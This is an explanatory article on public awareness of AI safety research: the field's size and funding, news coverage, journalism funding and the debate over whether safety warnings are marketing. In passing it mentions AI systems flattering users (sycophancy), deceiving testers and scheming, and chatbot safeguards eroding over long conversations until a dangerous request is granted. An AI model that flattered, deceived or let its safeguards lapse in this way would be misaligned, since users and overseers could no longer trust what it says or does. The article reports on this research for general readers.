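# Public awareness of AI safety research: media coverage, public knowledge and trust

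## AI safety research, the people who do it and what counts as public awareness

AI safety research aims to find, measure and reduce the ways AI systems can cause serious harm. Its older core is the technical problem of building systems that do what people intend. The field now also includes testing what new models can do, studying how they work inside, developing safeguards against misuse, and monitoring systems already in use. The risks it covers range from a chatbot helping someone write malicious software to existential risk, meaning the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally irreversible catastrophe.

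Public awareness of AI safety research is different from public worry about AI, because a person can worry about AI without knowing that some people study its dangers for a living. People offer three explanations for why the research might remain obscure: newsrooms focus on the large AI companies, audiences see safety warnings as company marketing, and the research is hard to convey.

### What the researchers do

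Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what people intend. One common method is to show people pairs of answers, ask which they prefer, and train the model to produce more of the preferred kind. But people like to hear that they are right, so the model can learn to flatter them, a problem called sycophancy. To reduce it, researchers might measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, change the training, and measure again.

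Model evaluation is the testing of AI models, often for unwanted abilities. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report in which outside experts grade AI companies, includes cyber-offence, autonomous replication and influence operations among the abilities developers should test for. Its criteria also include "human uplift trials", controlled experiments that measure how much AI raises a user's ability to do harm. Researchers might give two groups of novices the same dangerous planning task, let only one group use the model, and compare the plans.

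Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found a pattern of activity inside Claude that appeared when the text was about the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model began mentioning the bridge in answers about other topics. Researchers hope to find a pattern for deception that they can adjust in the same way.

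Some of these kinds of work are much more common than others. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong, used a language model to sort every paper that three leading machine learning conferences had accepted since 2019. It found 2,328 safety papers, including 657 on interpretability, 457 on alignment training, 55 on tests of dangerous capabilities and 34 on scheming and deception. Studies that catch a model deceiving its testers make the easiest headlines, but they are a very small share of the conference literature. Much work of that kind comes out in reports and blog posts, which the analysis did not count.

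### Who they are, and how many

Frontier companies, which build the most capable models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, employ their own safety researchers. Groups independent of these companies include specialist evaluators, university teams and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Among the evaluators, the nonprofit METR measures how much work models can do without human help, and Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their users or developers. The field is international. The many contributors to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) included people from India's IT ministry, the University of Oxford, the American nonprofit Palisade Research, a Chinese state research academy and the Chinese company Alibaba. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the nearest thing the field has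 to an official summary of evidence. More than 100 experts wrote it, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated its advisory panel.

Measured by accepted conference papers, the field is growing fast. In the LessWrong analysis, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, with one of the three conferences still to come). In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) ran a similar count over ten conferences and found a rise from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The two counts nearly agree for 2025, at 6.1% and 6.4%, but they overlap heavily because the ten conferences include all three from the LessWrong analysis, and those three supplied about 60% of the papers in the larger count that year.

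Both counts also define safety similarly. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page, part of a project that maps scientific literature, lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one American author, or 21% of the world total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, more than twenty times either conference count. Part of the gap comes from looking beyond a few conferences, and part from a broader definition of safety. Silva and Oduro object to the narrow definition, arguing that it counts loss of control and weapons as safety but leaves racism and discrimination to the neighbouring field of AI ethics. By their count, direct harms to society come up in 78% of ethics papers but only 11% of safety papers. People who worry about biased hiring software are therefore worried about an AI problem that most safety papers do not study.

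Companies produce a minority of AI safety research papers. In the LessWrong analysis, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies contributed to at most about one in ten of the papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader category, "safety and reliability", and compared five companies with six American universities up to March 2025. The companies had 383 papers and the universities 795, so the companies' share was about a third. That share depends on the researchers' choice of institutions, and including more universities would have lowered it.

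Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each drew more citations for their safety and reliability work than any of the six universities in the study. Their count left out system cards, the documents in which companies report the tests they ran on a new model, which reporters are likely to open on the day the model comes out. An earlier review, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), found only 80 papers from the same three companies and also missed research that they kept private or shared in some other form.

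Head counts are rougher. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) suggested that the people making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short digest of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Roughly 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The tally does not define a safety job, which could cover work as different as removing abusive content and studying deception in models.

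Estimates of the size of the whole field are little better than informed guesses. In the comments under lukeprog (2026), *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a forum post by Luke Muehlhauser of the funder Coefficient Giving, one reader extrapolated from older estimates to about 1,400 full-time people. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that this was probably too low because the older estimates undercounted company staff and missed academics. Dividing 373 by 1,400 would give the companies about a quarter of the workforce, but this share is unreliable because the two figures are based on different counting rules.

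Charitable funding is the easiest part of the field to trace. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* puts donations at around $9 million in 2017. In 2025 Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. The guide's best guess for all philanthropic funding up to mid-2026 is under $5 billion. 80,000 Hours is a careers charity and discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. These figures exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

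Independent groups rely largely on these grants, which may soon depend on the companies' fortunes. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI called in to investigate a 2026 incident involving OpenAI's AI agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. In September 2026, Coefficient's chief executive expected AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds, provided that Anthropic and OpenAI completed their planned stock market listings. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of the companies is coming to depend on their valuations. That may overstate the dependence, since the $40 billion is a forecast and nobody knows how much of it will go to safety. Still, a sceptical member of the public could reasonably ask where an independent researcher's salary ultimately comes from,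 since "independent" describes only who employs them.

### How a finding reaches a stranger

A finding usually first appears in a paper or a system card. If a company produced it, the company often publishes a plain-language post as well, and a reporter may work from the post because it is shorter and easier to use. Headlines, social media posts and short videos then repeat parts of the story. The names of the researchers can be left out at any of these steps.

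The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 shows the first few steps. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies, mainly from the companies' own system cards, papers and policies, and from a survey that five of the nine answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on 37 indicators. The Future of Life Institute put the findings on a web page in short, quotable pieces: Meta up from sixth to fourth place, xAI down from fourth to seventh, the French company Mistral "dead last". From there the story went out under headlines such as these:

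- Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)
- eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*
- MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*

None of the headlines names the institute or its reviewers. The only organisation any of them names is Anthropic, one of the companies under examination. In the articles themselves, Axios described the seven reviewers and the evidence behind the grades, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East named the institute. But someone who saw only the headlines would have gathered that AI companies are doing badly on safety, and perhaps that Anthropic is doing least badly, without learning that anyone outside the companies had checked. This is a single case, and a report card for companies is far easier to retell than a result in interpretability.

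### Three things that surveys can measure

Risk awareness is knowing or worrying about a danger from AI. Research awareness is knowing that AI safety research exists, who does it or what it has found. Credit is believing a safety finding or claim and attributing it to the people who produced it.

Denise, an invented respondent, is 52 and manages a pharmacy in Ohio. When a pollster asks how concerned she is about AI, she answers "very". She has seen a video about a chatbot that lied to its testers, and she thinks these systems could get out of hand. The pollster asks whether anyone studies that problem. She supposes the government must, but she can't name an organization that does or any of its findings. The pollster then reads out a real finding from a company's system card, and Denise says it sounds like a company showing off how powerful its product is. She has full risk awareness but almost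 no research awareness, and she gives the research no credit. A poll with only the first question would have recorded her as alert to AI safety.

A programmer might know exactly what METR does but distrust it because he thinks the whole field depends on money from the AI industry. He would be aware of the research without giving it credit. Someone else may give partial credit, believing a finding from a university team but attributing it to Google.

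### Reading the evidence

Survey questions about knowledge can be unprompted or prompted. Respondents answer an unprompted question from memory ("Can you name any organisation that tests AI systems for dangers?"). With a prompted question, they say whether they recognise a name they are given ("Have you heard of METR?"). Prompted questions produce higher figures, partly because recognition is easier than recall and partly because some people claim to know names they have never heard. Careful pollsters include an invented organisation among the real ones to see how many respondents claim to recognise it.

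Poll results depend on who answers as well as on what they are asked. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for instance because the pollster draws home addresses at random. An opt-in sample consists of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small payments, and the pollster weights their answers to match the population on traits such as age, sex and education. Opt-in samples can measure common opinions well, but they are less reliable for rare knowledge because some paid respondents click without reading. Suppose that 2% of people know of an evaluator, and that one respondent in twenty clicks at random on a yes-or-no question. The poll will then show that about 4.4% know of it, more than double the true share.

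A survey's margin of error covers only the chance error from random sampling. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give some answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With an even split, that is about 3 percentage points either way for 1,000 people and nearly 10 for a subgroup of 100. The margin does not account for leading questions, careless answers or a sample of the wrong people.

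Evidence about the news comes mostly from content analysis, which counts features of articles by fixed rules. A researcher might write a rule such as "record whether the first person quoted works for a company, a university, a government or none of these", apply it to several hundred articles, and have a second person code some of them again to see whether the two agree. The results depend heavily on the rules. Silva and Oduro's count of conference papers is also a content analysis. They had a language model put each paper into exactly one category based on its title and abstract, and they call the category definitions their main design decision. Similarly, a news story about fears of job losses that also quotes an alignment researcher could count as a story about work under one set of rules and about safety under another. A count of what newspapers printed also doesn't show what Denise read,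 or what she remembered a week later.

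## The case that newsrooms follow the companies

Few people read system cards or conference papers, so what someone like Denise knows about AI safety research depends largely on what reporters write about it. If reporters organise their coverage around companies, she could follow the news for years and be able to name several chatbots but no evaluators. This could happen just because reporters are short of time and companies are easy to cover, without anyone hiding the research from her.

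In May 2024, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, argued in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that industry sources lead the reporting on AI and that reporters often take their claims at face value. His main evidence was a British study from 2018, in which nearly 60% of articles followed industry products, initiatives or announcements and a third of the sources came from industry. He also cited Canadian research that found reporters treated AI more as business news than as science.

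Most of that evidence predates the boom in generative AI, as Nielsen acknowledges, and the claims he had in mind were about what AI can do, not how safe it is. He also called the coverage "generally positive", which no longer fits North America. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) found that news there stresses caution more than news elsewhere does, largely because North American news is more negative in general. Nielsen could still be right that companies lead the coverage, since even an alarming story about a chatbot can start from a company's announcement and quote only the company's staff.

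### Three theories of the news

Agenda-setting is the theory that people learn which topics matter from how prominently the news media cover them. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw first tested it during the 1968 American presidential election by asking 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which issues concerned them most. The voters' answers closely matched recent news coverage. McCombs's *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media* reviews the hundreds of studies that followed. Researchers typically rank issues by how much coverage they get and by how many people name them, then correlate the two rankings. Most of the correlations were +0.50 or higher, where 0 means no relation and +1 means the same order. A correlation alone can't show that the news shaped opinion, since both may respond to the same events, but McCombs also cites laboratory experiments that support the theory.

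McCombs extends the theory from topics to their attributes, the features that reporters emphasise. When a local newspaper in Indiana covered plans for an artificial lake, the aspects it stressed correlated at +0.71 with the aspects residents had in mind. The attributes of AI include its products, its share prices, its dangers and the people who study those dangers. If the news covers AI heavily but rarely mentions the researchers, the theory predicts that many people will know about AI's risks but few will know about the research into them.

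Coverage has the strongest effect on people who find a topic relevant and feel unsure about it. In one election study, the correlation between people's priorities and newspapers' priorities was +0.29 among those with little need for guidance and +0.68 among those with a lot. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) adds that coverage matters most for new technologies that people have little personal experience of. Hardly anyone meets an alignment researcher, though many people have now used a chatbot. But McCombs notes that saturation reporting on the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal failed to change how Americans judged the president's performance, because most of them thought the scandal irrelevant. More stories about evaluators might have little effect for the same reason.

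In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States*, Bennett proposed in 1990 the theory of indexing, which holds that journalists match the range of opinion in their stories to the range among officials with the power to affect the outcome. He recalls pressing the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw on why the network had nearly dropped El Salvador. Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do once Congress had fallen silent.

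In AI, the companies take the place of Bennett's officials, because they decide what gets built and released. The theory then predicts that a safety worry will get serious coverage when insiders disagree about it. A small example is the second episode of "Machine Gods", a podcast that two technology journalists launched with the American broadcaster NPR in October 2026. Its guests were two safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired (*Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR*, 2026).

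An information subsidy is ready-made material, such as a press release or a briefing, that makes a story cheaper to report. Oscar Gandy's *Beyond agenda setting information subsidies and public policy* (1982) describes how corporations, bureaucrats, politicians and consumer advocates use the media to influence policy, including policy on science and technology. Anyone can offer a subsidy, as the Future of Life Institute did when it cut its index into short, quotable pieces, but an organisation with a large communications staff can offer more.

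*Information Subsidy and Agenda-Building in Local Television News* tracked the material that reached an Indianapolis television station over four weeks in 1987. Less than a quarter passed the first selection. The station kept material from nonprofits and interest groups most often, and material from business and government least often. This is evidence against the view that newsrooms favour companies, though it comes from one local station nearly forty years ago. Companies can also get more coverage despite a lower acceptance rate if they send more material. For example, a company that places two of its twenty releases gets more airtime than a charity that places one of three.

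### From the launch to the story

Editors look for a news peg, an event that makes a story timely. A company creates one when it releases a new model, and it chooses the date. A university's finding that safeguards fail in long conversations will still be true a month later, so an editor can hold it for a quieter week.

The company can also do part of the reporter's work. It can brief reporters under embargo, an agreement not to publish before a set time, so their articles are ready when the model comes out. On release day, it can supply charts, a plain-language post and an executive to interview.

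The argument usually adds that specialist desks have shrunk, since a specialist with plenty of time could manage without this help. The evidence for that is thin. Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, describes steep financial problems at many media organisations, and the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* mentions major layoffs at NBC News in October 2025. Neither shows that science or technology desks lost staff. AI coverage may well be growing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a November 2025 review that appears on Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* page, saw "a lot more tech reporting and more every day". A safer claim is that the research has grown faster than the desks that cover it. By the LessWrong count, safety papers have multiplied about a hundredfold since 2019, and no newsroom has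 increased the staff available to read them by that much.

Hiring more reporters would not solve newsrooms' lack of access. Only the company and the people it gives access to can test a model before launch, and only the company can see how all its customers use it afterwards. Even the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute worked mainly from the companies' own documents.

Suppose a company and a university both find that a chatbot's safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on. The chatbot refuses a dangerous request at the start but agrees to it after fifty messages. The company studies a million real conversations and reports the problem in its new model's system card. The university team tests three older models on 2,000 simulated conversations and posts a 40-page paper. A reporter might spend their time roughly as follows (the hours are invented).

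| Task | Company's finding | University's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing about it | 0 hours (an invitation arrives) | 1 hour |
| Reading and understanding it | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Interviewing someone who worked on it | half an hour | 1 hour |
| Getting other people's responses | half an hour | 2 hours |
| Writing | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| Total | 3 hours | 10 hours |

In 30 working hours, the reporter could write ten company stories or three university stories. She could therefore end up writing mostly about companies without trusting or liking them more than universities.

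The company's story takes less work to report partly because the reporter can't check it. She would need the million conversations to confirm the finding, and the company will probably keep those private for good reasons. By contrast, other researchers could repeat the university's test in a few days. The example favours the argument, since many universities have press offices that could close much of the gap in reporting effort. Without that help, though, Denise is more likely to read that a company found a flaw in its own product than to learn that people outside the companies look for such flaws.

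### Whether the attention is proportionate

An editor could accept all this and still defend the focus on companies. Companies run the systems that people use and can fix their flaws. A flaw in a new model with millions of users matters more than the same flaw in three old models. Companies also do much of the research, including some of the most cited work. On this view, reporters would focus on companies even if every story were equally easy to report, because that is where the important things happen.

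Whether the attention to companies is proportionate depends on what it is measured against. The leading companies produced at most a tenth of safety papers in the LessWrong analysis and about a third in the comparison by Strauss and colleagues. If a newsroom took a third of its safety sources from industry, the same share as in the 2018 British study of AI news in general, that would be more than three times the companies' share of papers in the LessWrong analysis and about equal to their share in the Strauss comparison. If attention should instead reflect control over the systems in use, companies deserve nearly all of it.

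The editor's defence, that the companies are important, is a good reason to write about their models, but not to let the companies be the main judges of how safe those models are. Reporters at a murder trial write mostly about the defendant, but they don't rely on the defendant's lawyer for the facts.

Bennett's own standard supports the same conclusion. He thought it generally reasonable to give government officials a privileged voice because they answer to voters, except when official debate shuts out stable majority opinion or official conduct raises doubts about propriety. AI companies don't answer to voters, so the main reason for the privilege doesn't apply to them.

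Nielsen's evidence can't show whether newsrooms favor companies or cover their findings in proportion to their importance, because a count of articles doesn't show how many there should have been. A better study would pair safety findings that specialists rate as equally important, one from a company and one from outside the companies, both about the same current model. If newsrooms cover findings according to their importance, the two should get about the same number of articles.

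If the company's findings got more coverage, an experiment could show why. Researchers could randomly select half of a set of outside findings and give them the support a company's finding gets: a plain-language post, an embargoed briefing and someone available for interviews. If the gap closed, reporters had been favoring company findings because they took less work to cover. If it remained, reporters were probably giving findings extra weight because they came from companies, a problem that press officers for outside researchers couldn't fix.

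### Who pays for other coverage

Some funders try to help newsrooms afford stories that take ten hours of work. The largest effort to support AI reporting in the United States may be the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that began in 2022. According to the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page, its programme gives journalists three months of training and then nine months in a newsroom. Past hosts include CBS News, TIME and MIT Technology Review.

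In October 2026 Tarbell also pledged at least $10 million in grants to newsrooms and media projects by the end of 2027. Roush (2026) notes in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* that the money can pay for new reporting teams. "Machine Gods" received the first grant, of $480,000. Editor and Publisher's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* reports a separate $250,000 for an NPR desk that covers politics, money and power.

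Most of Tarbell's own money comes from Coefficient Giving, which gave 89% of the roughly $26 million that Manifund's database of AI safety grants records for Tarbell from 2022 to 2026. Coefficient is also a leading funder of AI safety research, so the same donor often pays both the researchers and the reporters who might write about them. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, calls Tarbell "close to the AI safety movement".

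In 2025, OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about a story by a Tarbell fellow, which reported that the company had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI pointed out that one of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, funded Tarbell, and NBC added a disclosure. According to Tani's 2025 article, the company objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself. Tarbell replied that it keeps its funders strictly separate from its fellows and never directs coverage. Manifund lists $150,000 from the institute, less than 1% of Tarbell's total.

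Tani found that fellows had produced scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still advised editors to think twice about reporters paid by an outside group with a point of view on the story. Even if a firewall stops a funder from changing articles, the funder can still decide which subjects get extra reporters, which is the kind of influence agenda-setting describes.

A dispute in November 2026 concerned Jasmine Sun, a newly hired New York Times opinion writer, and her funding from an investor in Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026), a Chinese article that relays the American site ZeroHedge, Sun had received $50,000 earlier that year through a reporting residency at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation whose Anthropic shares were worth over $55 million when trading opened. The Times published her essay about Anthropic's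 employees on the day the company set its share price, without mentioning the residency. The article acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of interference. The sum is the programme's standard package, which *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)* advertises with full editorial independence. Even so, the Times could easily have disclosed the residency.

AI companies fund journalism too. In July 2026 OpenAI committed another $5 million, plus $3 million in technology credits, to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. An OpenAI executive told Axios that such partnerships are consistent with the company's mission (*OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, 2026). In September OpenAI added $5 million in cash and $5 million in product credits for newsroom AI fellowships at the Lenfest Institute (Abu-Fadel, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*, 2026).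 Together, its cash pledges to the two programmes equal Tarbell's $10 million. This support can disappear quickly. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook and Google each committed more than $250 million to journalism over three years, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, later ended most of its funding.

The Pulitzer Center, which runs a rival fellowship, accuses large technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of promoting stories about extinction in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*. Its nine fellows for 2026–27, on five continents, each get up to $25,000 to investigate subjects such as data centres, surveillance and governments' use of AI. Omidyar Network, the Anthropic shareholder, is one of its funders.

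Neither fellowship is designed mainly to tell the public about AI safety research. The Pulitzer fellows study harms that most safety papers leave out. Manifund describes Tarbell's purpose as placing reporters in newsrooms "to cover AI companies and AI policy". The NBC story was about a company, even though a nonprofit had paid for it. Readers could learn from it how OpenAI treats its critics, but not how researchers test a model for deception.

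## The case that safety warnings work as company marketing

Even if a reporter covers a safety warning well, readers may take it for advertising, and many commentators tell them they should. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Within a week the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had called for AI development to slow down. Critics replied that the industry was promoting itself, an argument some of them had been making for years.

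### What the critics argue

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette companies. Kayser-Bril is head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making. In December 1953 American tobacco executives met in a New York hotel and agreed to defend themselves by saying that more research was needed. He argues that AI executives use a new tactic, drawing attention away from the harm their products do now and towards harm they might do later. In early 2023 politicians were discussing the European Union's AI Act and problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. By talking about the end of civilisation, executives could make those problems look small and argue that only they could control such powerful systems. Kayser-Bril doubts that anyone planned this at a secret meeting and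 thinks it more likely that the executives saw the message working and pushed ahead with it.

The science writer Philip Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. As a result, he says, journalists assume that the people who make the technology know best. Ball rejects that assumption in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), arguing that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it.

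Bode (2026) argues in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that doomsday talk helps companies overstate what their software can do and makes protectionist laws easier to pass. In Bode's account, it also puts some distance between executives and their bad choices, and distracts the public from less fantastical horrors, such as regulators that no longer function.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, blames activists and their funders rather than AI companies. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she traces the warnings to two overlapping movements: rationality, which grew up around the forum LessWrong, and effective altruism, which tries to direct charity to wherever it does the most good. She says that three rich donors, including Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, are responsible for hundreds of organisations devoted to existential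 risk, and that reporters who quote the warnings rarely mention the movements or the money. Her account fits poorly with the marketing argument, because if activists spread the idea first, the companies didn't invent it to sell chatbots.

Critics of the companies make four claims between them: that describing the product as dangerous makes it look powerful, that warnings lead to rules that suit large companies, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and that the speakers don't believe what they are saying. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a sincere warning can still attract investors, and a warning may be true even if the speaker doesn't believe it.

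### Danger as proof of power

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who chairs the communication department at Boston College, argues that the enormous sums invested in AI will pay off only if people adopt it throughout their working and personal lives. A warning that AI could wipe out civilisation also suggests that it is capable enough for routine tasks such as handling email. The warning can therefore be both alarmist and an advertisement, "intentional or not".

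In March 2026, Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* called AI companies' safety warnings effective for fundraising but scary for consumers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a responsible company should build the most powerful AI first, with strong guardrails, because less careful rivals otherwise would. Anthropic had raised $30 billion in February. But only 26% of voters in an NBC News poll viewed AI positively, and several AI chief executives privately told Axios they were nervous about a movement to ban it. The fundraising also doesn't show that fear attracted investors, since they had other reasons to want a share of a fast-growing company.

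Serazio also studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. In their advertising, companies apparently prefer to promise help with work.

The largest technology companies mostly played down the danger of AI, which suggests that danger does not sell AI in general. Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg of Meta in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training large models, likened the technology to a microwave oven. At the end of 2024, Elon Musk was the only serving head of a technology giant who had said outright that AI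 poses an existential risk.

Huang has not changed his mind since. In September 2026, Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown at a conference in San Francisco, and Huang told the audience to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

All this weakens the claim that safety warnings are an industry-wide marketing strategy, but it does less to weaken a narrower claim about specialist AI companies. Amazon has a retail business and Nvidia has customers waiting for its chips, but OpenAI and Anthropic have had to persuade investors that AI itself will be enormously valuable. Their leaders are also among those who have said it could cause human extinction. So warnings are most common at the companies where they would be most useful as a pitch. This pattern doesn't settle whether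 the warnings are marketing, because sincere worry should also be most common at these companies. People who expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful have the strongest reasons both to found such a company and to fear the result.

Share prices don't show whether safety warnings work as marketing either. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* reported that the Nasdaq fell 147 points on the Monday after the executives' statements in September 2026. That was well under 1%, and the executives had combined their warning with a proposal to develop AI more slowly. Investors may have disliked the proposal without being worried about the danger. A better test would look at prices after warnings without a call to slow down.

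### Rules that suit large companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules that should restrain it. In AI, this might happen if legislators who believe that AI could kill everyone required expensive tests before any company released a model. If the tests cost $10 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a startup with $5 million in the bank would have to close, leaving the large company with one fewer competitor. If the law exempted small developers, the burden would fall only on the large company. Whether a law favours big companies therefore depends much more on its details than on how frightened the legislators were.

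Bode predicts a lot of protectionist AI laws in 2027, which people will be able to check. Kayser-Bril offers evidence from the past, but it concerns rules becoming weaker. He notes that a 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated an extinction warning that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed that May. Seconds later she praised voluntary rules that large AI companies had designed in the United States, and within months, Kayser-Bril writes, she pushed to weaken much of the AI Act.

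The order of events fits his account but can't show that the warning caused the retreat. The two critics' accounts are also in tension, because Bode fears costly laws that keep small companies out, while Kayser-Bril describes weak laws that constrain no one. Large companies could profit from either. But if both strict and weak laws count as evidence of capture, it is hard to see what kind of law would count against it.

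The companies' conduct gives the capture argument only limited support. In 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed binding safety requirements on developers of advanced AI, and the governor vetoed it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been among the most prominent people warning about extinction. If the warnings were meant to produce regulation, OpenAI had a good opportunity to support it and opposed it instead. A defender of the capture argument can fairly reply that companies want only the rules they help to write, but the defender then has to identify those rules.

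Zuckerberg seems to have expected warnings to bring unwelcome laws. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, he met Musk in 2014 hoping to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do the world harm. Twelve years later, Axios also raised the possibility that doomsday talk could encourage voters to push for regulation. Regulatory capture is a weak explanation of why executives warn about extinction, because some of the large companies best placed to benefit from it have spent years saying there is little to fear, though it may well happen in a particular bill.

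### Attention to present harms

The claim that these warnings distract from existing harms doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, declines to guess what the executives believe, but argues that talk of existential risk is in any case a convenient way to avoid dealing with known harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* likewise urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The philosopher Huw Price, replying in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asked why people shouldn't care about both.

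Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether narratives about existential risk from AI distract people from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, conducted between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants from an opt-in panel. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

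Participants in one group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate risks, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing quality similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

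If doom stories distract people from immediate harms, readers of the extinction headlines should have rated those harms lower. The table below shows the effects of those headlines. The last column gives the p-value, roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect in points | Adjusted p |
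|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
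| Seriousness of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. The shift was modest, equivalent to about one reader in four moving up one point on a five-point scale. Of the seven results for immediate harms, six were positive, although only one of those was clearly different from zero. The seventh, −0.42 in the second experiment, was in the direction critics would predict and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. This negative result did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants.

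People in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely, regardless of what they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concludes that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

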